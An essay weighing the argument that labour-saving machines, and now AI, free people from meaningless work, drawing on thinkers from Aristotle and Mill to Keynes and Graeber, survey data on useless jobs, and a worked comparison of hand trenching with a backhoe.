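# Does Automation Free People from Meaningless Work? The Argument from Earlier Machines to AI, and the Objections

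## The argument, its premises and its history

An excavator with one driver does digging that once took a gang of labourers with picks and shovels. A dishwasher does a job that someone in the household would otherwise do by hand every evening. These are the two standard examples in the liberation argument, an old argument that labour-saving machines free people from bad work and so leave them better off. In both examples, the machine took over work that hardly anyone wants back. Many writers now reason the same way about artificial intelligence (AI) and office work.

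The dishwasher and the excavator differ in who owns the machine and whether the work was paid. People who buy a dishwasher keep the time it saves, and they lose no wage because nobody paid them to wash up. The excavator belongs to a contractor, and the labourers were digging for a living. Whether they gain depends on what they do next and who pays them for it. An office worker whose employer buys AI software is in much the same position as the labourers.

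Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The task premise: the machine takes over work that is burdensome or pointless to do. This is false if machines mostly take the tasks people like and leave them the tedious ones.
2. The time premise: the effort saved becomes free time or better work for the people who used to do the task. This is false if the saved hours go into more output or higher standards (an effect known as rebound), or if somebody else gets them.
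3. The income premise: those people keep a livelihood. This is false if the displaced digger ends up with neither a wage nor any other claim on what the excavator earns.
4. The meaning premise: apart from pay, they lose nothing of worth that they cannot get elsewhere. This is false if the job gave them skill, standing or a sense of being needed, and nothing outside paid work supplies it.
5. The extension premise: AI applied to office work resembles earlier machines in all four respects. This is false if even one of the other premises holds for excavators and fails for office AI.

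The task premise conflates two complaints about work. Digging and dishwashing are drudgery, meaning work that is heavy, dull or repetitive, however useful its product. Much of the desk work people hope AI will take over is closer to the pointless work that the anthropologist David Graeber wrote about, which the workers themselves think produces nothing anyone needs.

### Mill girls and self-moving shuttles

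In *On a Water Mill*, a Greek epigram from about two thousand years ago, Antipater of Thessalonica tells the women who grind grain by hand to stop work and sleep past dawn. Demeter, the goddess of grain, has given their job to the water nymphs, who turn the millstones by leaping onto a wheel. Antipater presents this as a return to an earlier life in which people ate without labouring. The poem contains both the task premise and the time premise, and the saved hours rightly go to the women who did the grinding. Antipater does not mention who owns the mill or what happens to grinders who are no longer needed.

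Some three centuries earlier, Aristotle had imagined in *Politics* tools that work by themselves, "obeying or anticipating the will of others". He wrote that if the shuttle wove and the plectrum played the lyre with no hand to guide them, master craftsmen would not need servants, nor masters slaves. He was explaining why masters do need slaves, though out of context the passage reads like a prophecy of emancipation by machine. It comes from a classification of household property in which he counts the slave as a living tool, and a few pages later he argues that some people are slaves by nature and that slavery is good for them. The self-moving shuttle would spare the master the expense and bother of servants, but Aristotle does not discuss what would happen to the slaves.

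### Mill's doubt, and what Marx did with it

By the middle of the nineteenth century, Britain had enough machines to test the argument, and John Stuart Mill doubted it. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he called it "questionable" whether all the machines invented so far had "lightened the day's toil" of a single person. The remark closes a chapter on the "stationary state", an economy in which capital and population have stopped growing. Earlier economists dreaded that condition, but Mill welcomed it. He reasoned that as long as the population kept growing, extra output would support more people at the old standard of living. Machines had enabled "a greater population to live the same life of drudgery and imprisonment", while manufacturers made fortunes and the middle classes gained comforts. If growth stopped, inventions could finally shorten labour, which Mill considered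 their legitimate effect, provided that institutions were just and people deliberately restrained population growth.

Mill therefore rejected the time premise for his own day and accepted it for a better-run future. He gave no figures on hours and went no further than calling the premise "questionable". The following decades turned out better than he expected. *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America* (Ramey, 2010) notes that by the 1930s the standard factory week had fallen significantly over a hundred years. The Breakthrough Institute's *Degrowth in the Age of Dickens* replies differently, arguing that Mill's view that rich countries no longer needed more production is now very old, and that few people today would accept a return to the British productivity of 170 years ago. That is probably true, but it shows that people value what machines produce, whereas Mill's doubt was about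 the working day of the people who used the machines. Someone can own far more than a weaver did in 1848 and still work as long.

Marx opens the chapter on machinery in *Capital Volume One* by quoting Mill's sentence, and answers that lightening toil is "by no means the aim" when capitalists bring in machines. Their aim is to make goods cheaper, which changes how the working day is divided between worker and employer. Suppose a labourer works ten hours, of which six produce enough value to cover the wage and four are the employer's gain. If machinery makes food and clothing cheaper, a lower money wage buys the same living, and four hours may now cover it. The day is still ten hours long, but the employer's share has risen from four hours to six. Marx called this relative surplus value. *Machinery and Modern Industry*, a study guide to the chapter, calls the result a paradox, because machines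 that reduce the effort in each product increase the total amount of work.

Mill and Marx agree on the observation but disagree about its cause. Mill thought the gains were lost to population growth and bad distribution, and that wiser policy could prevent the loss. Marx thought the time premise failed because the machine's owner decides what to do with the saved hours, and bought the machine in order to keep them.

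### Wilde, Keynes and Russell

The best-known modern defenders of the liberation argument wrote after this exchange and conceded many of the points made in it. None of them thought machines had already set people free.

Wilde makes the task premise most emphatically, in *The Soul of Man* (1891), first published as *The Soul of Man under Socialism*. He describes a man sweeping a slushy street crossing for eight hours in an east wind, and rejects all talk of the dignity of such labour: "Man is made for something better than disturbing dirt." He wants machines to mine coal, stoke steamships, clean streets and carry messages on wet days. On the income premise he is as bleak as Marx. In his example, one man owns a machine that does the work of five hundred, so five hundred people lose their jobs and go hungry, while the owner gets five hundred times what he should have. Wilde's remedy is common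 ownership, so that everybody benefits from the machine. He also adapts Aristotle's thought, arguing that the Greeks were right that civilisation needs slaves, but that human slavery is wrong, so the slaves must be machines.

Wilde takes it as obvious that the aim of man is cultivated leisure, and that anyone with time and an income would make or enjoy beautiful things. He does not ask whether a crossing-sweeper would miss anything about the job.

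In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during the Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that the slump was hiding a long upward trend. He predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, or compound growth of roughly 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. Within his own lifetime, he thought, farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they then used. He warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he judged it a temporary phase of adjustment. His forecast assumed no important wars and no important growth in population.

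Much depends on a distinction Keynes drew between two classes of need. Absolute needs, such as food and warmth, are the same whatever the neighbours have. Relative needs are for things that place a person above the neighbours, and Keynes admitted that these may be insatiable, because they rise with the general level. The forecast of leisure works only if, once absolute needs are met, most people prefer free time to the contest for position. Keynes expected that they would. A reader who expects the contest to continue has a reason to doubt the time premise that has nothing to do with employers or population. (Ramey's estimates for the United States suggest that leisure has so far responded only weakly to rising productivity.)

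The famous fifteen-hour week comes from this essay. Keynes based it on people's need for work, not on how much work production would require. He thought the habit of working was so strong that people would need some work to be content, so society should spread what was left as thinly as possible, and three hours a day would be enough. He viewed the prospect of so much leisure with dread. He pointed to the wives of well-to-do men, whom wealth had deprived of cooking, cleaning and mending and who could find nothing more amusing to do. He saw the rich as the first people to try a life of leisure, and thought most of them had "failed disastrously" at it. He quoted the epitaph of an old charwoman who looks forward to doing nothing for ever while others do the singing in heaven, and remarked that life would be tolerable only for those who sing, "and how few of us can sing!" The most quoted prophet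 of leisure therefore had serious doubts about the meaning premise. His evidence was anecdotal and came from the rich, who by his own account had no duties or ties, and he expected later generations to manage better with practice.

Two years later, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a four-hour day in *In Praise of Idleness*. He defined work as moving matter at or near the earth's surface, or telling other people to do so. He argued that some of this is necessary but that it is not one of the ends of life. If it were, a navvy (a labourer who dug canals and railways by hand) would rank above Shakespeare. His main example is a pin factory. Workers make all the pins the world needs in eight hours a day, and then an invention doubles what each can make. Pins are already so cheap that lowering the price would hardly increase sales. In a sensible world, Russell argued, everyone would work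 four hours instead of eight, but in the actual world the eight-hour day continues, some employers go bankrupt, and half the workers lose their jobs.

If a hundred workers used to spend 800 hours a day making the world's pins, and the same output now takes 400, all hundred can work four hours each or fifty can work eight. Russell's point is that the total leisure is the same in both cases, but everyone benefits in the first, while in the second it takes the form of unemployment. The example assumes fixed demand. If people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, the saved hours can go into extra output, and nobody need lose their job or work a shorter day. Competition is the other difficulty. An employer who keeps the eight-hour day and dismisses half the staff halves the labour cost of a pin, while one who cuts the day to four hours on full pay saves nothing. The second employer is at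 a disadvantage unless a law or an agreement binds all employers, which may be why Russell asked for an "organized diminution of work" and did not leave the matter to individual firms.

He was more optimistic than Keynes about whether people could find meaning in leisure. He granted that a man who had worked long hours all his life would be bored if he suddenly became idle, but blamed this on the long hours and poor schooling. He wrote that he had never heard working men call manual labour the best part of their lives. This is a recollection, not a survey, but it is at least about workers, whereas Keynes had argued from the example of the rich.

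### Less toil, shorter hours, better jobs or no jobs

Writers who make the liberation argument are not all promising the same thing, and an objection that ruins one promise can leave another untouched.

The most modest version of the argument promises only less toil. By this standard, a digger who moves into the cab of an excavator and works the same ten hours has gained, even if the working week never gets shorter and he is no happier overall. In *What Will AI Do for Our Happiness?*, a July 2025 column for the syndicate Creators, the commentator Ben Shapiro argues that a technology should reduce misery, which is different from bringing happiness. Keynes's worry about the idle rich does not count against this version. Evidence that machines make the remaining work worse, or that the people they relieve of toil become poor, would defeat it.

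Keynes and Russell promised shorter hours, which rebound obviously threatens. The economist Tyler Cowen holds a cautious version of their view. In his talk *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, he thinks that after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do), many jobs will still require humans and total leisure will probably rise, though he doesn't specify over what period. He adds that AI has so far made him busier.

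Others promise better jobs. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, in a February 2026 paper quoted in Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026), define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable". The blog contrasts telephone switchboard operators, whom technology replaced outright, with its author's own work. Looking up a cited article used to require a walk to the library stacks. Now it takes a moment at the desk, so the author checks many more articles. The author gained no free time, which a strict believer in shorter hours would count as a failure, but considers the job improved. The promise of better jobs also depends on which tasks are automated. Olson (2026), a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, warns against handing over the tasks that make work fulfilling, and says nobody is asking whether the surviving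 jobs will be worth doing.

The largest promise is a world without jobs, or without necessary ones. The complaint that saved hours fill up with more work doesn't apply here, because machines would do that work too. But the argument then depends entirely on the income and meaning premises, since nobody would have a wage to fall back on or be able to look for a more satisfying job. Collier (2026), in *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, describes an emerging consensus that if AI overtakes people at every economically necessary task, relationships will be what remains to give life structure and meaning. Collier thinks this prediction is right and fears it. The essay also supports the meaning premise by arguing that before industrialisation few people thought work in itself could be dignified or meaningful. If so, looking to a job for meaning is fairly recent and may not be permanent.

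### The argument about AI

Schlott (2026) makes the simplest current version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute that uses history as a guide and concludes that technology makes lives better. The commentary relies on the extension premise and treats the other four as settled. Anyone who shares Mill's doubt will ask whose lives improved, and whether they improved because work became lighter or only because goods became cheaper.

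Arthur Brooks, a social scientist at Harvard and a former president of the American Enterprise Institute, made a more ambitious case in a 2026 column for the Free Press, "It's 2028: AI Has Made You Much Happier". The column, whose opening is reprinted in RealClearBooks' *AI Has Made You Much Happier* (2026), responds to a viral scenario by Citrini Research in which AI eliminates jobs in nearly every industry by 2028. Consumer spending then collapses, firms adopt more AI to cut costs, and unemployment deepens until markets crash and mortgages fail. Brooks accepts the date and much of the automation but imagines a happy outcome.

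The column's argument depends on a distinction between "complicated" problems, which effort and technology can solve, and "complex" ones such as love, faith and suffering, which they cannot. Patheos' *The Dignity of the Work AI Is Supposed to Liberate Us From* quotes the column at length. Most jobs mix the two kinds of problem. Brooks argues that AI will take over the complicated part, including data work, endless email and "the vast majority of meetings", and that people will fill the time with the complex part. In the column's imagined 2028, friendships flourish, birth rates recover, and philosophy courses and houses of worship are full. Incomes are safe because AI has "mostly stabilized the macroeconomy". Citrini and Brooks mainly disagree about that last step, which the scenario assumes without argument.

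Brooks rests his case on a difference between AI and earlier technology rather than on excavators. He says that AI removes the tedious tasks themselves, whereas social media offered a complicated solution to the complex problem of loneliness and made it worse. He therefore does not need the extension premise, but he has to show directly that AI will meet the other four premises, without a track record to cite. He concedes that some people already use AI as a substitute for company, as they used social media, but expects them to stop.

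In *The Dignity of Work in Catholic Social Thought*, the sociologist Anne Hendershott objects to the distinction, arguing that work forms character and skill and that Brooks treats the slow acquisition of skill as a nuisance. In the passages that Patheos reproduces, Hendershott argues that preparing a lesson or grading a paper cannot be separated from teaching, because such tasks are "the substance of the vocation itself". The first objection, that all work forms character, would also count against the excavator, and few people would give up excavators on that ground. The second, that the tedious and valuable parts of a job are often the same activity, is narrower and harder for Brooks to answer. It applies more strongly to teaching, and to any writing in which people work out what they think, than to washing plates.

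*AI as Liberation*, published in the religious journal *First Things* in January 2026, concedes more on the meaning premise than Brooks does. It grants that high achievers may lose some of their prestige, but argues that human genius that has "lashed itself to spreadsheets" will be free to consider the value of things, and that people will rediscover that they matter because God made them. This fully answers the loss of status only for readers who share that belief.

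Heads of AI companies have tended to predict what machines will be able to do, which is not yet an argument that automation will free people. Robertson (2026) reports in *If Elon Musk is right and AI makes jobs extinct* that Musk asserted that within ten years AI and robots would be able to do every job, mental or physical, much better than any human. Even if he is right, his prediction does not settle who will have an income, and Robertson asks what people would do with the free time. Olson suggests that technology executives may since have stopped predicting the end of jobs.

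Borretti (2026), in *Our Servants Will Do That For Us*, accepts the argument for earlier machines but rejects the extension premise. Borretti describes the past 250 years of automation as overwhelmingly positive because engineers could mechanise only tasks for which somebody could write down an effective procedure, and those tasks were drudgery. On this account, essays, proofs and good software design escaped automation only because nobody knew how to automate them, as did some tedious chores like life admin. General AI would remove that limit, and no natural boundary between bad work and good would then stop automation.

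Borretti defines drudgery as any task a machine can perform, which makes the historical half of the argument true automatically. If drudgery instead means heavy, dull or repetitive work, then whether past machines took mainly drudgery is a question for historians, and the answer could be no. The point about the future still holds under this definition. Aristotle's own examples already included both drudgery and other activities, since a day at the loom may well be drudgery, but people play the lyre because they want to.

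## Heavy, dull, pointless and low-status work

When people call a job meaningless, they may mean that it is heavy, dull, pointless or low-status. Heavy work wears out the body, and dull work gives the mind nothing to do. Work is pointless when nobody needs what it produces, and low-status when other people look down on it and on whoever does it. Many jobs have several of these faults, and a machine that removes one may leave the others.

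Digging a drainage ditch by hand is heavy, mostly dull and low-status work, but it is not pointless, because the field floods without the ditch. Contractors buy excavators because people still want ditches. The excavator's success therefore shows that machines can relieve people of useful drudgery, but it is no evidence that they remove pointless work.

Washing up at home is lighter than digging but about as dull. It is also useful, because the household needs clean plates. Nobody pays for it, so it has no job title for others to rank. The dishwasher, like the excavator, took over a task whose results people wanted.

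Hospital cleaning is harder to classify. In 2001, the organisational researchers Amy Wrzesniewski and Jane Dutton described cleaners who had the same duties on paper but understood them differently. Some saw the job as unskilled and did only what it required. Others saw themselves as helping to care for patients, talked to patients and visitors, and fitted their cleaning around the work of the ward. Outsiders give both groups the same low status, and mopping is equally tiring for both. A machine that mopped the floors would spare the first group a chore, but it might take away the second group's reason for being in patients' rooms.

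A well-paid analyst whose reports nobody reads does work that is light, prestigious and perhaps interesting, but useless. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Will AI kill meaningless jobs?*, reprinted from the New York Times, describes Brad Wang, a software engineer who spent 15 months at Google on a project that his superiors kept going without expecting ever to release it. At Facebook, he spent over a year on a product that its main customer called unhelpful. He compared the experience to baking a pie that goes straight into the bin.

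Workers escape heavy or dull tasks when a machine does them instead, but a pointless task is pointless because its product is useless, and automation doesn't change that. If an analyst writes a report that nobody reads, the report will still go unread when software writes it. The firm doesn't need software to eliminate this work, since it could stop producing the report tomorrow and save the analyst's salary. If it hasn't done so, the job persists for some reason other than the cost of writing reports.

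### Why Graeber thought pointless jobs survive

In *On the phenomenon of bullshit jobs*, David Graeber (2013) argued that technology had made Keynes's fifteen-hour week possible. Over the twentieth century, farming, industry and domestic service shed workers, while professional, managerial, clerical, sales and service jobs grew from a quarter of American employment to three quarters. He thought consumerism could not explain this, because few of the new jobs had much to do with making or delivering consumer goods. Many were in administration, corporate law, public relations and finance, and he believed the people doing them often privately thought their jobs did not need to exist.

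In the book that followed, he defined a bullshit job as paid employment "so completely pointless, unnecessary, or pernicious" that even the employee cannot justify it, although the employee feels obliged to pretend otherwise. The definition covers only paid work, and it makes the worker the judge. He distinguished bullshit jobs, such as the analyst's, from "shit jobs", such as the ditch digger's. *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2022) explains that shit jobs may be socially valuable but bring poor rewards.

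Graeber's explanation in the essay was "moral and political". A population with free time is dangerous to those in power, he argued, and it suits them that people regard work as a virtue in itself. He did not think anyone had designed the system. The book adds mechanisms at the level of the firm. Graeber (2018), in *Bullshit Jobs*, describes five types of pointless job:

- Flunkies exist because powerful people treat underlings as badges of prestige.
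- Goons exist because rivals have them, as when one firm hires a top law firm and its competitors feel they must do the same.
- Duct tapers deal with the consequences of a problem that the organisation finds harder to fix than to live with.
- Box tickers produce paperwork to certify that something has happened, and the paperwork comes to matter more than the thing itself.
- Taskmasters are largely a side effect of impersonal authority in big organisations.

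These pressures are old, so Graeber needed another reason to think that pointless jobs had multiplied. He proposed a system he called managerial feudalism. When the rich make their money by extracting it through finance instead of producing goods, they have less reason to invest in production and more reason to maintain a retinue, whose members then acquire retainers of their own. In Soffia and colleagues' account of the theory, automation helps make this possible by releasing large numbers of people from useful labour.

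Politicians can also have a motive to keep such jobs. Graeber quotes an interview in which Barack Obama, then US president, said that supporters of a single public health insurer point to savings on paperwork, but that those savings represent one to three million jobs. Obama asked where those people would go. Graeber reads this as an admission that the government protected useless work. The question could also come from concern for people who would lose their income, but either way a known inefficiency survives because it employs people.

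If Graeber is right, making office work cheaper would not necessarily eliminate pointless jobs. He imagines a new university dean who hires five or six extra staff as a mark of importance and only then decides what they will do. Software that did their work would not remove the dean's reason for hiring them. A fall in legal prices could even increase pointless work. If each company hires lawyers because its rival does, both can then send more documents without either gaining. Managers also have less reason to ask whether anyone needs a form if filling it in costs almost nothing. AI seems most likely to reduce duct taping, the patching of faults that could be repaired, because it might make the repairs cheap enough to do. But it might equally make patching so cheap that nobody bothers with repairs. Wang expects pointless work to persist in Silicon Valley too. As far as he could tell, his unused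 code existed to get his bosses promoted, and he predicts that if AI writes such code, engineers will find other ways to seek promotion.

### The reply that somebody was willing to pay

Economists object that firms do not like wasting money. An article in the Economist, published within two days of Graeber's essay and quoted at length in his book, argued in effect that he had mistaken dull work for pointless work. Modern production is so complex, it argued, that firms must split its management into tiny specialised tasks. On this view, a clerk who handles one document in a long supply chain is like an assembly-line worker who fixes the same part all day. The work is tedious, and the clerk may never see what it contributes, but the goods would not arrive without it.

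Graeber answered with figures on American universities. Between 1985 and 2005, student enrolments rose by 56 per cent and faculty by 50 per cent, while administrative staff rose by 240 per cent. He argued that teaching had not become several times more complicated over that period. He replied to those who blame regulation that from 1975 to 2005 the number of administrators and managers rose by 66 per cent at public colleges and by 135 per cent at private ones, where he expected government to have less influence. The first comparison seriously weakens the claim that complexity explains all administrative growth. But most universities are not firms competing for profit, so they are a poor test of whether competition reduces waste. The added staff are also not necessarily useless, since some may run services that did not exist in 1985.

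*Value creation, bullshit jobs and the future of work*, a post on Seth's Blog by the marketing writer Seth Godin, takes the economists' argument further. Godin argues that people create a job when they think its value exceeds its wage, so over time there are no pointless jobs. A job that seems useless to the person doing it may still serve a purpose, like ballast in a boat. He includes status for the boss among the kinds of value a job can have.

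Using that example concedes much of Graeber's argument. He never denied that a flunky is worth the wage to a manager who feels grander for having one. The disagreement is over whether making the manager feel grander counts as a use. Prestige of this kind is one of Keynes's relative needs. If every manager on a corridor hires another assistant, their ranking is unchanged and the company pays for all the assistants. Managers also usually hire with the owners' money, so their willingness to pay shows what the job is worth to them, not necessarily to the firm.

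Godin nevertheless expects AI to remove many of these jobs, because he thinks managers will start to gain status from having fewer staff. Managers would then be cutting jobs more to follow fashion than to save money. This is consistent with Graeber's theory, since a manager who gains prestige from running a lean department has a reason to dismiss subordinates kept for show. Whether pointless jobs disappear or multiply would then depend on what impresses other managers, which is hard to predict from the price of software.

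### How many people call their own job useless

Graeber relied mainly on a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37 per cent of British workers said their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world. Researchers have since asked different samples different questions. Dur and van Lent (2019), in *Socially Useless Jobs*, used an international survey of more than 100,000 workers in 47 countries, carried out in four waves between 1989 and 2015. Soffia and colleagues used the European Working Conditions Survey, whose interviewers visit people at home, and left out the self-employed. Walo (2023), in *‘Bullshit’ After All?*, studied the United States.

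| Survey | What it asked | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Whether the job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | British workers, 2015 | 37% no, 13% don't know |
| Dur and van Lent | Agreement with "My job is useful to society" | More than 27,000 workers in 37 countries, 2015 | 8% disagreed, 17% neither agreed nor disagreed |
| Soffia and colleagues | How often they have "the feeling of doing useful work" | 29,784 employees in 28 EU countries, 2015 | 4.8% rarely or never |
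| Walo | How often they feel they do useful work and have a positive impact on community and society | 1,811 US workers | 19% rarely or never |

The wording of the questions probably explains most of the spread. Three of these sources give figures for roughly the same people in Britain in 2015. YouGov found 37 per cent, Dur and van Lent's survey found 10 per cent, and Soffia and colleagues found 5.6 per cent for Britain and Ireland together. The share falls as the question gets easier to answer favourably. A plumber who would feel silly claiming to contribute to the world may readily agree that plumbing is useful to society, and hardly any plumber would deny having done useful work. Graeber's definition covers only jobs so pointless that their holders cannot justify them, so the YouGov figure includes many people he did not mean to describe.

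Estimates also depend on how doubtful answers are counted. The New York Times article cites Dur and van Lent's study for the claim that a quarter of workers see their jobs as potentially pointless. That figure combines the 8 per cent who disagreed that their job was useful to society with the 17 per cent who took no position. Graeber did something similar with the "don't know" answers in the YouGov poll. He also argued that if 37 per cent of jobs are pointless, then 37 per cent of the rest must exist to support them, which takes the total above half. Soffia and colleagues object that this breaks his own rule that workers are the best judges of their work. People in supporting jobs who think their work is pointless are already in the 37 per cent, and he has no grounds for counting the others.

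Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, a newer edition of the European survey, is based on 36,644 interviews in 35 countries. It reports that more than 80 per cent of workers in the EU find their work useful. The remaining share, nearly 20 per cent, is not directly comparable with the earlier 5 per cent in useless jobs, because it may include people who feel useful only sometimes.

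None of the surveys that repeat a question over time show the rapid growth in pointless jobs that Graeber believed in. In Dur and van Lent's data, the share went from 6 per cent in 1989 to 10 in 1997, back to 6 in 2005 and then to 8 in 2015. In the European data, it fell from just over 7 per cent in 2005 to 5.5 in 2010 and 4.8 in 2015. Computing became vastly cheaper over these years. If cheaper office work routinely multiplied pointless jobs, these figures should show some sign of it. They don't, but cheap computing didn't abolish pointless jobs either.

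The surveys measure whether people find their jobs useful as a whole, so they miss pointless tasks within useful jobs. A nurse who spends an hour a day on forms that nobody reads will still call nursing useful. Graeber tried to fill this gap by citing a report that American office workers spent 46 per cent of their time in 2016 on email, administration, wasteful meetings and interruptions for non-essential tasks. But as Soffia and colleagues point out, people who say they deal with email have not said that the email is pointless.

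### Which workers say it

In the European survey, manual workers were more likely than office professionals to call their work useless, the opposite of what Graeber expected. The share was highest, at 15.2 per cent, among labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport. It was 9.7 per cent among refuse workers and others in elementary jobs, 8.1 per cent among cleaners, and 1.9 per cent among business and administration professionals. Graeber also argued that student debt pushes graduates into pointless jobs, yet among young people in Britain, where graduates have heavy student debt, non-graduates were twice as likely as graduates to find their work useless.

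Dur and van Lent's question about society gives more mixed results. Labourers, assemblers and machine operators again have high shares, at close to 14 per cent. But finance managers, sales and marketing professionals and insurance agents score above 14 per cent, and economists are among the twenty occupations with the highest shares. The figure is 11 per cent in business as a whole and 3 per cent in the public sector. The two surveys can both be right about finance, because a fund manager who makes money for clients may feel useful every working day and still doubt that society is any better for it.

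Walo's American results are more favorable to Graeber. People in the occupations he singled out, except law, were significantly more likely to consider their jobs socially useless. Walo also found that alienation played a part, so the study supports Graeber's choice of occupations more than his claim to have found the whole explanation.

Soffia and colleagues think the explanation lies in how employers treat people. They compared nearly sixty features of jobs with the feeling of usefulness, and the most closely related was whether the immediate boss respects the worker as a person, with a moderate rank correlation of about 0.32. The correlation was almost as high for being able to apply one's own ideas, and a little lower for having enough time to do the job. They draw on Marx's idea of alienation, which holds that work damages people when it gives them no room to use and develop their abilities.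 On this reading, many labourers who call their work useless are describing how their supervisor treats them, even though the road they are building is useful. Dur and van Lent found no link between the quality of a country's management and its share of useless jobs, but their management data covered only manufacturing in fourteen countries, so the two results hardly conflict.

Both studies measured workers at a single point in time, so they cannot establish what causes what. A person who is already miserable may judge both the boss and the job harshly. There is good evidence for the misery itself. In Britain, workers who felt useless averaged 49.3 on a wellbeing index, while others averaged 64.5. Dur and van Lent found that among people who want a socially useful job, those who lack one are less satisfied by almost half a standard deviation, about as large a difference as job security makes.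 Their wages do not make up for it. But half of those in useless jobs say they don't mind, so only about 4 per cent of all workers both consider their job useless to society and want a useful one.

### Who gets to call work meaningless

One objection to these counts is that outsiders should not decide which work is meaningless. Columnists who look forward to the end of email and meetings are usually describing what bores them. Gene Veith, a Lutheran who writes on the religious site Patheos, defends these ordinary tasks against Arthur Brooks. He concedes that teachers tend to enjoy the classroom and dislike marking, but argues that planning, research, logistics, email and even meetings have a value like that of writing, in which people gather their thoughts and communicate with somebody. His defence works well for tasks that are dull but useful, and much less well for tasks that serve no one.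 One of Graeber's correspondents, Elliot, processed compensation claims for an accountancy firm that was paid by the case. He reported that the firm deliberately trained staff badly so that cases had to be redone, and that people printed and destroyed the same documents half a dozen times. He later became a cleaner, which he called the least pointless job he had ever had.

The natural reply to the objection is to let workers decide whether their own jobs are meaningless. Graeber said that he was writing about people who were convinced that theirs were, and that he would never contradict those who were convinced they contributed something. This is a good rule, but neither he nor his critics follow it. He lists cleaners and manual labourers among the plainly useful, though they are more likely than most to say their jobs are not useful, and he suspects that office workers secretly think their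 jobs are meaningless but don't tell the interviewer. Soffia and colleagues also overrule workers when they conclude that bad management can blind people in valuable jobs to their true contribution.

Workers' ratings can settle whether a job feels pointless to the person doing it, but they are only evidence about whether anyone needs the product. Elliot could see that the documents went into the bin, but a clerk at one end of a long supply chain may have no way of knowing what happens at the other. In the University of Zurich's account of his study, Walo similarly says that poor working conditions can make useful work seem pointless. Ratings also tend to mix pointlessness with dullness. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) asks workers to rate individual tasks on five statements drawn from Graeber's theory, and *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) found that the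 tasks scoring highest on such a scale were mostly routine and repetitive.

Workers can also come to see their work as pointless when the work itself hasn't changed. In *Why Is Everyone In Tech So Sad?*, Horwath (2026) describes well-paid technology workers who have begun to suspect that office work is, and perhaps always was, pointless. On a commuter train, he listened to a man spend half an hour on a call about profit margins and then start knitting a hat for his niece because he wanted "to do something". Horwath, who directs AI operations at a creative technology company, hears similar talk from senior people whose jobs look fairly safe. His evidence is conversation among his peers, and in the 2015 European survey managers and professionals were the group least likely to call their work useless. But they answered before machines could do much of their work. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of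 Wired, told the New York Times that automation might make some things "seem more meaningless than they were before". If he is right, some office workers will come to rate their jobs as pointless because AI can do them, and a later survey could then make it look as if AI had been taking over pointless work all along.

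## Excavators and the end of hand digging

Digging is useful drudgery, and few people do it by hand if they have a choice. That makes the excavator the strongest historical case for the liberation argument.

The backhoe, a bucket on a jointed arm that digs by pulling earth towards the driver, took over most hand trenching. On many models, the arm sits at the back of a tractor with a loading shovel on the front. Steam shovels were at work in American cities by 1901, but they were bulky and better suited to big cuttings than to drain trenches. Compact hydraulic backhoes became common on ordinary building sites in the decades after the Second World War. The U.S. Army training manual *Field Fortifications* (1968) lists backhoes, bulldozers and scrapers as equipment for larger trenches, and on the same page describes digging with an entrenching tool, a helmet or a bayonet.

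### A hundred metres of trench

Suppose a builder needs a trench for a drain, 100 metres long, 60 centimetres wide and 1.2 metres deep. That means removing 72 cubic metres of earth. Planning Planet's *Excavate By Hand*, a table of work rates for people who schedule construction projects, gives 0.57 cubic metres an hour for firm soil at this depth. At that rate the job takes one labourer 126 hours, or a gang of sixteen about a day. The soil makes a large difference:

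| Soil | Cubic metres dug per hour | Hours for the whole trench |
|---|---|---|
| Loose sand or soil | 0.66 | 109 |
| Firm sand or soil | 0.57 | 126 |
| Clay or heavy soil | 0.46 | 157 |
| Gravel | 0.45 | 160 |
| Boulder clay | 0.38 | 189 |

Digging also slows as the trench gets deeper. In firm soil, the rate falls by a third between 1.5 and 3 metres down, and by half below that. These hours leave out wheeling the soil away, which estimators should cost separately from loosening it and throwing it out, according to Engineers Edge, a reference site for engineers. If the gang had to barrow all the earth 20 to 50 metres, that would add another 34 hours at Planning Planet's rate.

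The digging rate can be roughly checked against the 1968 manual, in which the U.S. Army expected soldiers to dig the first 90 centimetres of a fighting trench in about two hours in ordinary soil. At 0.57 cubic metres an hour, a man would dig about two metres of a trench 60 centimetres wide to that depth in that time, which seems a reasonable share for soldiers who need room to work.

The builder could instead use a small backhoe. If its bucket lifts a fifth of a cubic metre and the driver empties it twice a minute for 45 minutes of every hour, the machine moves 18 cubic metres an hour and finishes the trench in four hours. The driver will probably need help, because machines usually can't dig the exact shape required, and the U.S. Army expected men to finish the job by hand. If one labourer trims the sides throughout, the trench takes eight labour-hours instead of 126.

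The backhoe figures are assumptions, but the result doesn't depend much on them. At half the assumed speed, the machine would still need only 16 labour-hours. The comparison somewhat overstates the saving because it leaves out the labour of building, fuelling and repairing the backhoe, but that labour is spread over a great many trenches, so each one's share is small.

### Injuries and strain

Firm soil weighs roughly 1.7 tonnes per cubic metre, so the sixteen labourers would lift about 120 tonnes in a day, or more than seven tonnes each. The backhoe driver works levers and stays out of the trench, where the walls can collapse. The U.S. Army advised that trenches deeper than 1.5 metres usually need support for their sides, whatever the soil.

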